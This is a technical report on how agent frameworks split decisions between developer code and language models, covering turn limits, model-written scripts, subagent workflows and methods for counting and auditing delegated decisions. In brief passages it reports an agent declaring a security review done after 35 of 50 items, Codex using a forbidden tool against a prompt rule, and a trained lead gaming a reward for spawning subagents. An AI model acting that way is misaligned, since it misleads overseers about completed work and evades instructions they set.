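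### Recording what ended a run

The stop branch needs particular care because either the model or the code can end a run cleanly. Anthropic's harness labels a run "success" if the model finished normally, and uses separate labels for runs that hit a turn limit, a budget limit or an error. These labels correspond closely to the selector of the stop branch.

OpenAI's framework raises an error at the turn limit, but a developer can add a handler that returns a prepared message instead, such as "I couldn't finish within the turn limit." This message looks like the agent's own answer to the user. LangChain's call limits can also end a run without raising an error.

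A run that ends in a refusal can also look like a success. LangChain notes that model providers report a refusal as a successful response, so telling the two apart takes an extra check. The model chose to stop, but it didn't complete the task. Anthropic's results show a refusal in a separate field that gives the reason the model stopped writing.

### How the frameworks present the choice

Microsoft describes three positions on a spectrum from "model decides everything" to "code decides everything". The first is a single agent with tools, the second is a workflow whose graph controls the process while agents handle the steps that need reasoning, and the third is a workflow with no language model. Developers choose separately for each step whether to use an agent, ordinary code or a person.

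Microsoft's line is a sensible way to plan an application, but it mixes how much the model decides with whether the program uses a model. The joke pipeline would fall somewhere in the middle of the line, even though it delegates no branches, just like a program without a model.

Microsoft's accompanying table has a similar problem. For each question about control, it lists one mechanism to use if the answer is "the model" and another if the answer is "the developer". For handling a partial failure, the model's column lists retry logic inside the tools, which a developer writes. For deciding when to ask a human, it lists approval for individual tools. The model triggers the request by choosing the tool, but a rule in the code determines that the tool needs approval. "Model decides everything" is therefore a loose description even of Microsoft's own open agents.

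The table compares five frameworks as their vendors documented them in 2026. The table's figure for OpenAI's default turn limit comes from Tessl's copy of the reference for an older version, 0.6.0.

| Framework | Default or starting point | What a developer can fix in code | What ends a run | Vendor's advice, with dated changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain's LangGraph | A graph that the developer draws, which can contain a tool-calling loop | Normal and conditional edges, call limits, approvals, retries | No node has work left, or the run exceeds 25 super-steps | Use agents where problems and solutions are unpredictable |
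| OpenAI's Agents SDK | Tool-calling loop | Turn limit, checks on input and output, tool approval, trimming of history | A reply of the required type with no tool calls, or the turn limit (10 in version 0.6.0) | Use the SDK for custom tools and workflows, and the hosted Agents API for long tasks that OpenAI manages |
| Microsoft's Agent Framework | A single agent with tools, then workflows if needed | The graph, points where a person decides, checkpoints to resume from | The model stops, or the workflow reaches its end | Try simpler patterns before workflows |
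| Google's ADK 2.0 | An agent or a graph, both run by the same graph engine | Edges, a default route, retries, human input | The model stops, or the graph reaches its end; a LoopAgent needs a limit or an exit signal | Since mid-2026, use a graph where you can map the workflow |
| Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK | Tool-calling loop | Tool lists, permission modes, hooks, turn and cost limits | A reply with no tool calls; no turn or cost limit by default | Set a budget for agents in production |

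Strands Agents, Amazon's framework, likewise has graphs with conditional edges, and it supports execution limits on graphs that contain loops.

Google's advice shows the clearest dated change. *Welcome to ADK 2.0* gives the general release dates as 19 May 2026 for Python, 30 June for Go and 21 August for TypeScript. Around the time of the Go release, Google said that early agents were commonly built with a long prompt listing the steps, and now advised, "If you can clearly map the workflow, use determinism." Its reasons were reliability and cost, though the savings it reported came from an illustrative test with simulated tool responses.

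The earlier version of ADK already kept the order of steps in code, using templates that ran them in a fixed sequence, in parallel or in a loop, so the update isn't simply a move from models to code. Google has now superseded those templates with graphs and with "dynamic workflows", in which a developer writes ordinary "if" tests and loops in a programming language. The TypeScript version still runs the old templates but logs a warning. The update gives developers more ways to write branches themselves, whether they are moving from an open agent or from a rigid template.

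Google's tutorial *ADK 2 Orchestration* bases the choice of orchestration method on what the developer knows before the input arrives. It recommends a graph if the developer can draw the whole flow, collaborating agents if the developer knows the team but not which of its agents a request will need, and a dynamic workflow if the task's shape depends on the input.

Microsoft and Google both want code to handle a process with a known order, so they would probably agree on most finished designs. They differ more on where to start. Microsoft tells developers to try an agent or another simple pattern before a workflow, because simple patterns are easier to set up and debug. Google tells them to start by asking whether they need an autonomous agent at all.

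The terms a framework uses are poor evidence of how an application divides decisions between code and the model. In ADK 2.0, even an agent with a completely open loop runs as a node in the graph engine. Microsoft lets developers wrap a whole workflow so that other software calls it exactly as it would call an ordinary agent.

Documentation can't show which options deployed applications use. One company could leave the Claude Agent SDK's turn limit unset and approve every tool in advance, while another limits the agent to 30 turns and read-only tools. Both would be following the documentation. Defaults are only a little more informative, because developers change them for practical reasons. On its troubleshooting page, for example, LangChain tells developers with complex graphs to pass in a higher limit, and the sample code there uses 1,000.

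You can answer many of these questions by reading the application's own code, but not all of them. For example, OpenAI runs the harness for customers of its Agents API, so the customer's code doesn't contain the loop.

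## Counting decisions when the model writes the code it runs

In a plain tool-calling loop, each action the model takes appears in the trace as a separate entry. A model that writes a program can put dozens of actions into one entry, along with the loops and "if" tests that determine which actions run.

### How the model acts through a script

Suppose a company wants to know which of 20 employees have gone over budget. With ordinary tool calls, the model requests each employee's expenses in turn, and thousands of expense lines pass through its prompt. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, a page of developer documentation, describes an alternative:

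1. The model writes a Python script that calls the expenses tool as a function, once for each employee.
2. The script starts in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach.
3. When the script reaches a tool call, it pauses while the developer's application runs the tool.
4. The result goes back to the script, which continues. The model doesn't see this result.
5. When the script ends, the model receives only what the script printed, such as the names of the people over budget, and carries on with the task.

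The model makes no choices between steps 2 and 5. If one employee's records look odd, the script either already has a rule for that or carries on.

The approach goes back to CodeAct, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024. Two of their experiments help separate the benefit of the code format from the benefit of loops and "if" tests. In the first, every task needed a single tool call, so there was nothing to loop over, and code was the best format for 8 of 17 models. In the second, which had 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, code was best or tied for best for 12 of the 17. This suggests that a good part of the advantage came from being able to write control flow, though the tasks differed in other ways too. Wang and colleagues also point out that with requests in plain text or JSON (the structured format most tool calls use), a developer would have to build a special tool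 to imitate an "if" test inside an action.

### Current versions

Many of the newer versions build on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools that Anthropic launched in November 2024. *Code Mode* (Varda and Pai, Cloudflare, 26 September 2025) converts MCP tools into programming functions and gives the model just one tool, which runs code. Varda and Pai argue that models have seen a huge amount of real code in training but only contrived examples of tool calls. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* described much the same idea in November 2025. There, each tool is a file in a folder, and the model opens only the files it needs.

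OpenAI has since added its own version, described in *Programmatic Tool Calling*. Its coding agent, Codex, also has one. The source code change *Add code_mode experimental feature (#13418)* lets the model send raw JavaScript that calls other tools, and a later change, *Code mode on v8 (#15276)*, runs that JavaScript in a built-in copy of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) also lists Hugging Face's smolagents among the frameworks that treat code as the default way to act.

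| System | What the model writes | Where it runs | Can the model also call tools directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's programmatic tool calling | Python | A container that Anthropic hosts | The developer sets this for each tool |
| OpenAI's Programmatic Tool Calling | JavaScript | A fresh V8 runtime for each script | The developer sets this for each tool |
| Cloudflare's Code Mode | TypeScript | A sandbox with no internet access | No |
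| Codex's code mode | JavaScript | A V8 runtime inside Codex | Yes, when the feature first appeared |
| mini-SWE-agent | A shell command | A new subshell each time | No, the shell is the only tool |

Mini-SWE-agent needs no special feature to let its model write control flow. The model writes one block of shell commands per turn, according to Barbaste and colleagues, and the shell is a programming language with loops and conditions. The same is true of any agent with an unrestricted terminal, so a framework without a "code mode" may still let its model write branches.

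### What scripts save

The largest savings come from counting tokens, not from testing agents on tasks. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives a saving of 98.7%, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, in a worked example of loading fewer tool descriptions. Carey's *Code Mode*, which shares its main title with an earlier Cloudflare post, describes a server that gives an agent access to Cloudflare's more than 2,500 operations through two code-running tools. The descriptions of these two tools use about 1,000 tokens, and Carey calculates that describing every operation as its own tool would use 1.17 million.

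Savings on actual tasks are smaller and depend on the type of task. In Anthropic's internal tests, scripts cut billed input tokens by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, without changing accuracy. On τ²-bench, whose customer-service tasks need only one or two tool calls per turn, scripts raised costs by about 8% and left scores unchanged. On web-research benchmarks, adding scripts to basic search tools improved performance by an average of 11% with 24% fewer input tokens.

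Patel and colleagues compared scripts with JSON tool calls on 309 tasks in August 2026. Eleven of 14 models did at least as well with scripts. The other three, all from OpenAI, scored 20 to 27 points lower with scripts because they wrote line breaks incorrectly and their longer scripts crashed. This pulled average accuracy across all 14 models down to 77.0% with scripts, compared with 78.6% with JSON calls. Scripts used more tokens for small jobs and fewer once a task needed more than about 26 calls.

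Scripts handled very large batches better than JSON calls did, at least for one model. Claude Sonnet 5 issued every required JSON call in batches of up to 70. In batches of 100, it never issued the full set as JSON, but its scripts made all 100 calls every time. GPT-5.6 Sol completed batches of 100 with both methods.

The tools in this comparison were dummies that returned whatever arguments they received, so no condition in the models' code could depend on a real result. The experiment therefore measures how accurately models write tool calls, but not whether they write good conditions.

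*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary tool calls with scripts written by the model, using tools on ten MCP servers. Tasks that often took dozens of turns with ordinary calls took one or two script runs, with results of similar quality in most settings. Scripts scored lower on some tasks that spanned three servers, usually because of a mistake in the overall plan, such as a missing conditional branch. An agent working step by step could sometimes recover from such a mistake.

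The effect of limiting a coding agent to running code may depend on the harness. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help* (2026) found that this limit made a clear difference to cost in Codex but not in Claude Code. In Codex, the limit was only an instruction in the prompt, so the study also tested how well the model follows such an instruction. In 110 Codex transcripts, the model used the forbidden editing tool 4 times under the code-only rule, compared with 344 times without restriction.

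### One script and 200 invoices

Suppose an accounts department asks an agent to check May's invoices and open a ticket for any that charge more than the original order. The model writes this script:

```
invoices = list_invoices(month = "May")
opened = 0

for invoice in invoices:
    # branch point 1: check another invoice, or finish
    if invoice.total > invoice.order_total:
        # branch point 2: open a ticket, or don't
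        open_ticket(invoice.id)
        opened = opened + 1

print("Tickets opened:", opened)
```

There are 200 invoices, and 12 fail the test. A trace of the model's conversation shows one action, running the script. The log of tool calls shows 13 calls, one to fetch the invoices and 12 to open tickets. The script has two branch points, both written by the model, and the computer performs the "if" test 200 times. Neither the trace nor the log records the 188 invoices that passed.

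*HyperTool* (2026) trains models to combine short sequences of tool calls into blocks of code, which it describes as changing the unit of tool execution that the model sees. This also changes the unit recorded in the trace, so a drop from 13 actions to one doesn't mean the model controls less.

Turn limits and tool lists also become unreliable measures when the model can write scripts. Hermes, one of the agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied, has a limit of 90 turns but doesn't count any turn that runs a script. Carey's server has only two tools, but a script can combine thousands of operations in any order.

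The delegated share can take almost any value. Suppose the harness makes ten other branching decisions during the invoice run, each at a different branch point in the developer's code. The model chooses to run the script and later to stop.

| What is counted | Model's decisions | All decisions | Delegated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script as a single action | 2 | 12 | 17% |
| Branch points, credited to their author | 4 | 14 | 29% |
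| Executed branches, credited to their author | 202 | 212 | 95% |
| Executed branches, credited to their executor | 2 | 212 | 1% |

The last two rows leave out the loop's own checks for remaining invoices, which would add 201 decisions but no information. Even so, the model's share of decisions in the same run is 95% or 1%, depending on whether the 200 tests count as decisions by the model that wrote the rule or by the computer that applied it.

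The second row is the best basis for a main figure. If the department had 2,000 invoices, the number of executed tests would rise tenfold, but the model would have made no more choices. The 200 tests also aren't independent judgments. If the model wrongly ignored delivery charges, every invoice with one would get the same wrong answer. The executed count is still worth reporting because it shows how many invoices a mistake in the rule could affect.

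### A procedure for counting

The first step is to save every script that ran, including those that failed. OpenAI returns the script in an item called `program`, and Anthropic returns it in the block that starts the code run. Failed scripts matter because, in the workflow that Felendler and colleagues describe, the model reads the error message and writes a revised program, so one task can involve several versions. The saved copies also need to be checked for missing code. OpenClaw, for example, hides credentials in the scripts it stores, and its masking can affect other parts of a script when the code is long or in a form it doesn't recognise.

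**2. Parsing the script reveals its branch points.** A parser breaks source code into its grammatical parts, and Python includes one called `ast`. Searching only for "if" and "for" would miss error handlers, early exits and "while" loops, which are also branches. In a shell command, `&&` is a branch because the second command runs only if the first succeeds.

Some tests filter data without changing what the program does next. One of Anthropic's sample scripts keeps only the log lines that contain "ERROR", which affects what the model reads afterwards but not which tool the script calls. Another reads a whole file if it is small and a summary if it is large, so its test determines which tool runs. Filtering tests need their own column because they fail Weng and colleagues' criterion for decision-relevant output if you look only at the script, yet the model's next choice may depend on what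 the filter removed.

**3. Log the tool calls and link them to their script.** Anthropic and OpenAI both label each nested call with the identifier of the script that made it, in a field named `caller`. Shell commands have no such label. A harness that records only the command and its output will miss any other programs the command started, so the sandbox has to log those.

**4. Count the branches that ran.** The tool log alone isn't enough for this, as the 188 missing invoices show. You can either add counters to the script before it runs, or rerun the saved script afterwards on the recorded tool results and count the branches then. Rerunning leaves the live run untouched, but it can give a different count if the script uses the time or random numbers. The recorded results must also replace the real tools, or the rerun will open another 12 tickets.

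**5. The report should list authored and executed branches separately.** The entry for the invoices would be one script, two branch points authored by the model, 200 tests executed by code, and 13 tool calls. If the model revises a script, the report should count its branch points again only where the revision changed them, and include the number of versions that ran.

### Reading the script before it runs

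A script is complete before it runs, so you can read it much as you can read the three-line thermostat. Carey says the code "acts as a compact plan". The model sets the rule for all 200 invoices before the script fetches any of them, whereas in a tool-calling loop the model could change the rule at the 150th.

This gives a reviewer a chance to intervene that a tool-calling loop doesn't offer. A person could notice the missing delivery charges in a few seconds, and an automatic check could reject any script that calls a payment tool. But most of these systems run the script immediately. In *Code execution with MCP* (2025), a comment on Anthropic's post, mbgsec asks why, and proposes that tools written by a model be reviewed before agents can use them freely. Anthropic already describes agents saving working scripts as functions for later use. If the accounts department approved the invoice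 script and ran it every month, it would work like a developer's fixed pipeline. The record should still name the model as the script's author, and add who approved it.

Developers could build a review step into the existing services. When a script first calls a tool that the developer's application runs, both Anthropic and OpenAI return the call and the full script together. The application could hold back the result while someone reads the code. OpenAI's scripts can affect outside systems only through their tools, so if the application runs all of those tools, the script can't change anything outside during the wait. On Anthropic's service, the reader would have about four minutes before the script stops waiting.

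The script's source shows the rule for opening a ticket but not how many tickets the script will open, which depends on the invoices. In some scripts, the source doesn't show every branch either, for example when the script runs code it receives as data or calls a model partway through, as scripts that start and coordinate subagents do.

Settling the rules early also makes scripts less suitable for tasks that need judgment along the way. OpenAI recommends scripts where the control flow is predictable, and direct tool calls where each result should influence the model's next decision or where an action needs approval. Felendler and colleagues likewise found that step-by-step calls suited tasks such as judging which search results are relevant, because a script has to set its conditions in advance. An invoice for the right amount from a supplier that doesn't exist would pass the test in the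 invoice script. A model reading all 200 invoices might notice the fake supplier, but it would cost far more and there would be no rule to check beforehand.

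## Counting decisions when the model starts other agents

The accounts department could have a model read all 200 invoices while code sets the order of the work. A script could go down the list and start a subagent for each invoice, with instructions to check the charges and look up the supplier. Each subagent would run its own tool-calling loop and decide when to stop. The main session's trace would include the script's launch and the final report, but none of the subagents' decisions.

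How much authority the model has when it starts other agents depends on who decides how they are set up and coordinated. The developer can fix the agents and their order, let the model pick from roles the developer defined, let it write the instructions for new agents, or let it write the program that coordinates the agents. In the table, the lead is the model in the session that starts the other agents.

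| Arrangement | Who sets the number of agents | Who sets the task | Who sets the tools | Who sets the underlying model | What ends an agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed team | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | The agent finishes its part, or a limit in the code |
| Defined roles | Lead | Developer writes the role, lead writes the assignment | Developer | Developer, though the lead can sometimes override this | The subagent finishes, or a limit in the role |
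| New instructions | Lead | Lead | Usually the harness | Usually the harness | The subagent finishes, or the lead interrupts it |
| Model-written program | The program, often from the length of a list | The program, often by filling in a template | Usually the harness | The program, or a default | The subagent finishes, or the harness gives up on it |

The word "usually" allows for systems like AOrchestra, whose lead chooses the tools and the underlying model for each subagent.

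Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) calls a fixed team a static workflow, in which a developer's own program coordinates several sessions of Claude Code. Such a program has to handle every case that might come up, so it tends to be more generic than one written for a single task. Claude Code has built-in features for the other three arrangements.

### Subagents

In Claude Code, a role is a text file with a name, a description and standing instructions. It can also list the permitted tools, name a model and set a maximum number of turns. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude uses the descriptions to decide when to delegate. It then writes a message describing the task, because an ordinary subagent can't see the conversation so far. A user can require a particular subagent by typing its name after an @ sign, but Claude still writes that message.

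The lead agent, Claude, can override the role file's choice of model when it starts a subagent, unless the user has forced a single model on all subagents. If the subagent reaches its turn limit, the harness stops it and returns the output marked as partial, and Claude then decides whether to resume it.

A model may have written the role file. Anthropic's tutorial has new users ask Claude to write the file and then check it. A role that looks developer-defined may therefore contain only the model's text, and readers can't tell this from the file's location. The record needs to include who wrote the file and who approved it.

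If no specialised role fits, Claude can start a general-purpose subagent. This subagent has standing instructions written by Anthropic and every tool available to subagents, so only Claude's message is specific to the task. Claude can also start a "fork", a subagent that inherits the lead's whole conversation, instructions and tools.

### Agent teams

An agent team consists of full Claude Code sessions that message each other directly and can share a task list. The feature is experimental and off by default. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that Claude chooses the number of teammates unless the user specifies it. Once the user enables teams, Claude can also form one without being asked, because giving a subagent a name usually launches it as a teammate.

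The lead can assign tasks, or a teammate that finishes one can take the next free task from the list. In the second case, the selector is the teammate instead of the lead, and a file lock prevents two teammates from taking the same task. Code also blocks each task until the tasks it depends on are complete.

If the lead is in plan mode when it starts a teammate, the teammate prepares a plan and sends the lead a request to approve it. Claude Code approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The lead can't refuse at that point, so there is no branching decision to count, even though the approval looks like the lead's decision in the messages.

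### Dynamic workflows

In late May 2026, Anthropic released dynamic workflows, in which Claude writes a JavaScript program that coordinates subagents. The announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, puts the scale at tens to hundreds of parallel subagents in one session. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* includes a small example that checks a web application for missing access controls. In pseudocode, it looks like this:

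```
found = agent("List every .ts file under src/routes/.")

# branch point 1: start another auditor, or finish
for each file in found.files:
    agent("Audit " + file + " for missing authentication checks.")

return the audits that finished
```

If the folder has 60 files, the program starts 61 subagents, one to list the files and one to audit each file. Claude wrote the loop once, the first subagent's list determined the number of auditors, and ordinary code started them. If the first subagent leaves a file off the list, no agent audits that file, and the trace contains no decision to skip it.

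Other programs have more branches. They can start agents in rounds until a round finds nothing new, have a model classify each task before routing it, or run a tournament in which judges compare two attempts at a time. A program can also choose a cheaper model for some stages. It can't read files or run commands itself, so it has to start an agent to do either.

One reason to use such a program is so that a single long session doesn't decide when to stop. Anthropic describes Claude addressing 35 of the 50 items in a security review and declaring the job done. Code that loops over the list gives every item to an agent, though each agent can still do its item badly.

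Anthropic's documentation compares the arrangements by who decides what runs next. Its table includes skills, which are saved instructions that Claude follows in the main session.

| | Subagents | Skills | Agent teams | Workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step | Claude, one turn at a time | Claude, guided by the saved instructions | The lead, one turn at a time | The script |
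| What holds the results so far | The main session's context | The main session's context | The team's task list | The script's own variables |
| Typical size | A few tasks per turn | A few tasks per turn | A few long-running sessions | From dozens of agents to hundreds |

This is a good guide for choosing a feature, but it needs two changes before it can serve as a measurement. For agent teams, it omits the tasks that teammates pick for themselves. For workflows, it names "the script", which only executes a plan that Claude usually wrote, perhaps a minute earlier. The script also decides only the order in which agents start, since each subagent's model still chooses its own tool calls.

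Workflows that run in exactly the same way can have different authors. Anthropic supplies the script for `/deep-research`, a built-in workflow that searches the web and checks the claims it finds. A user can also save a script that Claude wrote, with or without editing it, and run it again as a command. Claude Code keeps a copy of the script from every run, so an auditor can compare versions.

Claude Code also lets the user review a model-written script before it runs, which most systems for running model-written code do not. In manual mode, the user sees the planned phases before each run and can open the script. In auto mode, the user approves only the first launch. When the "ultracode" setting is on, Claude plans a workflow for every substantial task, and auto mode skips that first approval too. These settings change how many decisions the user makes, even when the script stays the same.

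Users can't give new instructions to the workflow once it is running, although agents can still ask for permission to use a tool. If a person has to sign off between stages, Anthropic advises running each stage as a separate workflow.

### Limits on the number of agents

The limits below applied in October and November 2026. The last row describes a beta feature of OpenAI's Responses API that lets a model create and coordinate subagents without orchestration code from the developer.

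| System | Agents running at once | Total number of agents | Nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code subagents | 20 by default | No limit per session | Three layers below the main session by default |
| Claude Code agent teams | No hard limit; Anthropic suggests starting with 3 to 5 | No hard limit | Teammates can't start teammates |
| Claude Code dynamic workflows | Up to 16 by default, adjustable to 256 | 1,000 per run | Subagents can't start workflows |
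| OpenAI's Responses API | 3 by default | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

A limit on how many agents run at once slows a large job down but doesn't limit the total number of agents, because each agent that finishes makes room for another. Of these systems, only dynamic workflows have a hard cap on the total. Claude Code doesn't check the limit of 20 when Claude resumes a finished subagent, and doesn't enforce it while ultracode is on.

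Depth matters because each layer can multiply the number of agents. By default, OpenClaw allows five layers of subagents and five active children per agent. Those two limits alone would allow 155 subagents in three layers and 3,905 in five, although OpenClaw's other limits would stop a run well before that.

Claude Code also gives Claude a target of fewer than 10 agents per workflow on most plans. This is advice in the prompt, so it is a prompt-only rule in Weng and colleagues' terms, while the code enforces the cap of 1,000. Claude Code also warns when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or is on course to use more than 1.5 million tokens, but the warning doesn't pause the run.

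### Who decides whether to delegate

OpenAI's Codex shows how this decision can move from the user to the model. In *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, Willison reported the general release of its subagents on 16 March 2026 and found them very similar to Claude Code's. In May, OpenAI's *Subagents* stated that Codex would start a subagent only when the user explicitly asked. By default, it allowed up to six open agents and one layer of nesting.

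By September, according to OpenAI, Codex would also delegate when a project's instruction file or a skill called for it. A user who never mentions subagents could therefore get none from Codex in May and several in September, due to a line in a file someone else wrote. In ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's related product for general tasks, a setting called Ultra lets the model delegate without being asked.

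After a user asks for delegation, the model often has to fill in the details. A HexDocs guide for a library that connects to Codex separates the choices the library's code can make from those left to the prompted model. The model decides how many subagents to start and which role each one gets, and the library has no function for making these choices in code.

Codex's experimental spreadsheet tool, documented in May, instead starts one subagent for each row of a file and fills in a template with that row's data. One tool call on a file with 300 rows would start 300 subagents, so the number of agents depends only on how many rows the file has.

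### Reported gains and token costs

Anthropic's 2025 research system is an early example of a lead agent that writes its subagents' assignments. Anthropic reported that a Claude Opus 4 lead with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research evaluation. It also found that multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained about 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from using more tokens rather than from how the lead divided the work.

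Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained a model specifically to delegate. The announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, describes the resulting "agent swarm" as a research preview. According to the technical report, also titled *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), the lead agent learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that score well. The subagents' models stayed fixed, so that a good or bad result would change only how the lead coordinated them. The training tasks suited parallel work but included no instruction to use it.

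The score for each attempt had three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf is the quality of the final result, r_parallel rewards starting subagents, and r_finish rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fell to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the result counted.

The r_parallel reward gave the lead points for starting subagents, because without it the lead could settle into doing everything with one agent, which the Kimi Team calls "serial collapse". But a lead rewarded this way may start many subagents without dividing the task usefully. The Kimi Team calls this "spurious parallelism" and used r_finish to discourage it. A high agent count is therefore weak evidence that a model is coordinating well or making many meaningful choices.

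On searches that cover many items, the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. The F1 score, which combines the share of correct items found with the share of found items that are correct, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. The Kimi Team limited its runs by the length of the longest chain of steps, not by the total number of steps. This allows a swarm to do far more work than a single agent, which may account for part of the gain.

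Anthropic's main example of dynamic workflows is a rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript. Jarred Sumner used several workflows to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Eleven days after the first change, the Rust version had about 750,000 lines of code and passed 99.8% of the existing tests. In one workflow, hundreds of agents translated files in parallel, with two reviewers for each file. The new version was not yet in production when Anthropic described it. The example shows that dynamic workflows can handle a job of this size, but there was no comparison run to show whether they work better than a single agent or a fixed team.

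Anthropic warns that workflows can use substantially more tokens than a typical session but gives no general figure. It suggests trying a workflow on a single folder first. For agent teams, it says token use grows linearly with the number of teammates.

### Measuring the delegation tree

The sessions in a run form a tree, with the lead at the top. In a hypothetical example, a lead starts four agents that make 15 tool calls each. One of them, agent A, also starts two agents that make 10 tool calls each.

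```
lead: 4 delegations
├── agent A: 15 tool calls, 2 delegations
│   ├── agent E: 10 tool calls
│   └── agent F: 10 tool calls
├── agent B: 15 tool calls
├── agent C: 15 tool calls
└── agent D: 15 tool calls
```

The lead's trace shows four delegations, while the agents below it make 80 tool calls (4 × 15 + 2 × 10). Most harnesses also record delegations as tool calls, so delegations need a separate column from the 80. Suppose a developer wrote the standing instructions for agents A and B, and the lead or agent A wrote all the instructions for the other agents.

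| Measure | How to count it | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | All sessions below the lead | 6 |
| Depth | Layers below the lead | 2 |
| Width | The most agents on any one layer | 4 |
| Share of work outside the main session | Tool calls below the lead, divided by all tool calls, without delegations | 80/80, or 100% |
| Share of subagents whose instructions the model wrote | Subagents with no standing instructions from a person, divided by all subagents | 4/6, or 67% |

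If the lead had also made 20 ordinary tool calls, the share of work outside the main session would fall to 80/100, or 80%. Tool calls are a rough unit of work, because one call may read a line and another may run a program for an hour. Token use is a useful second measure.

The share of model-written instructions depends on which text counts. In this example, the model wrote the assignments for all six agents, so the share is 100% if we count assignments. It would also be close to 100% for ordinary subagents in Claude Code, because the model writes nearly all of their assignments. Standing instructions differ more between applications, so they should be measured separately. Built-in roles need their own category because the framework's vendor wrote their instructions.

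Counting the whole tree also changes the delegated share. The lead makes five decisions, four to delegate and one to stop. The agents below it make 88, consisting of 80 tool calls, two delegations and six decisions to stop. The lead's trace contains only 5 of the model's 93 decisions. If the developer's code made five other branching decisions in the main session and none elsewhere, the delegated share would be 5/10, or 50%, from the lead's trace alone and 93/98, or 95%, from the whole tree.

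A single share for the whole tree also has a weakness, because tool calls far outnumber decisions about coordination. If a developer fixed the same six agents in advance, the model would still choose all 80 tool calls and make six decisions to stop. Its share would remain high even though it didn't choose the number of agents or their tasks. Reporting one share for coordination (starting agents, assigning tasks and ending the whole run) and another for decisions inside the agents avoids this problem.

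With a dynamic workflow, the lead agent's trace might contain a single call to launch the script. The script's branch points belong in the coordination count, credited to Claude because it wrote the script, and the agents the script starts belong in the executed count. A loop that starts 60 auditors adds one branch point to the coordination count and 60 agents to the executed count.

None of these measures shows how long a user has to wait. The Kimi Team uses "critical steps" for that, by adding up the longest chain of work at each stage:

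critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

S_main,t is the number of steps the lead takes in stage t, and S_sub,i,t is the number that subagent i takes. Only the subagent with the most steps counts, because the others finish while it is still working. In the example, suppose every tool call is one step, starting a group of agents is also one step, and agent A starts its two agents together and waits for them. Agent A's branch takes 15 + 1 + 10 = 26 steps. The lead's step brings the total to 27, not counting the final reply. The same work would take 82 steps if no agents ran in parallel.

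Ten more agents with 15 tool calls each would add 150 tool calls but leave the number of critical steps at 27. Critical steps therefore measure time, not cost or how much the model decides.

To build the tree, you need to know which agent started which. In the Responses API, OpenAI gives each agent a path such as `/root/reviewer/tester`, which shows its depth. The hosted Agents API issues an event for each new subagent, and OpenAI documents a field that identifies the agent that requested it. The event stream can omit the content of messages between agents, so you may be able to see which agent started which but not the instructions it gave. Claude Code stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file and deletes it after 30 days by default, so anyone who saves only the main conversation will lose most of the tree.

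## Scoring delegated control from source code and documentation

You can learn a lot about who makes an agent's decisions from its source code, without any transcripts. An auditor takes one fixed version of the software, lists the points where a run could branch, and records who selects the branch at each. Researchers have published three audits of roughly this kind, covering ten applications, 13 coding agents and 11 coding harnesses. Only the first measured whether different people would score the same code the same way.

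### An audit in seven steps

1. Pin the version. Record the commit (the identifier of one exact state of the source code) and the configuration files. Some settings may come from elsewhere. As of July 2026, OpenAI's servers sent Codex its prompts and some of its tool settings while it ran, according to Barbaste and colleagues, so an auditor would need to save those too.
2. Trace the main loop. Follow the code from the user's request to the model call, then to the part that reads the reply and acts on it. The loop may not look like one. Rombaut found that the coding agent Cline has a function that calls itself again for every round of tool use.
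3. List every exit from the loop and every conditional step inside it, including error handlers. In mini-SWE-agent, a finished task and an exceeded limit both end the run by raising an exception, so the condition at the top of the loop shows neither.
4. Note the default for each limit, and whether the application changes it. A limit that is missing from the application's code may still have a value in the framework.
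5. Classify who selects each branch: the developer's code, the model, a person, or a mixture. If the rule is in a prompt, record its author and its executor separately.
6. Cite the file and line for each entry. Rombaut's template keeps what the code does apart from how the auditor classifies it, so a reader who rejects the classification can still use the observation.
7. Have a second person repeat steps 2 to 6 without seeing the first person's answers. Compare their lists of branches before their classifications, because an agreement score can't reveal a branch that one of them missed.

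If part of the code is closed, the vendor's documentation can fill some of the gaps. Entries based on documentation need a label saying so, because outsiders can't check them against the source.

Part of a record for the coding agent Aider could look like this:

| Branch | Who selects | Rule or default |
|---|---|---|
| Add a file to the chat | The user, or the model by naming the file in a reply | The user can add any file |
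| Call the model again after an edit | Code | Yes if an error check or a test fails, up to three times by default |
| End the turn | Code | When nothing is left to fix, or at the limit |

The evidence for the second row is line 932 of `base_coder.py` at commit 861a1e4d15, where Rombaut located this loop. The default of three comes from Barbaste and colleagues, who read a later version, so a careful auditor would check it against the pinned commit. The model's faulty edit causes the failed test, but a developer's rule determines what happens next, so the decision is scored as the code's.

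The first row shows why a second rater is useful. Rombaut writes that Aider's model never opens a file it wasn't given or decides to look at another part of the project, but Weng and colleagues found that Aider adds a file to the chat when the model names it. They may have read different versions of the code, or one of them may have missed something. A second reading of the same commit would settle the disagreement.

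### Ten applications and three raters

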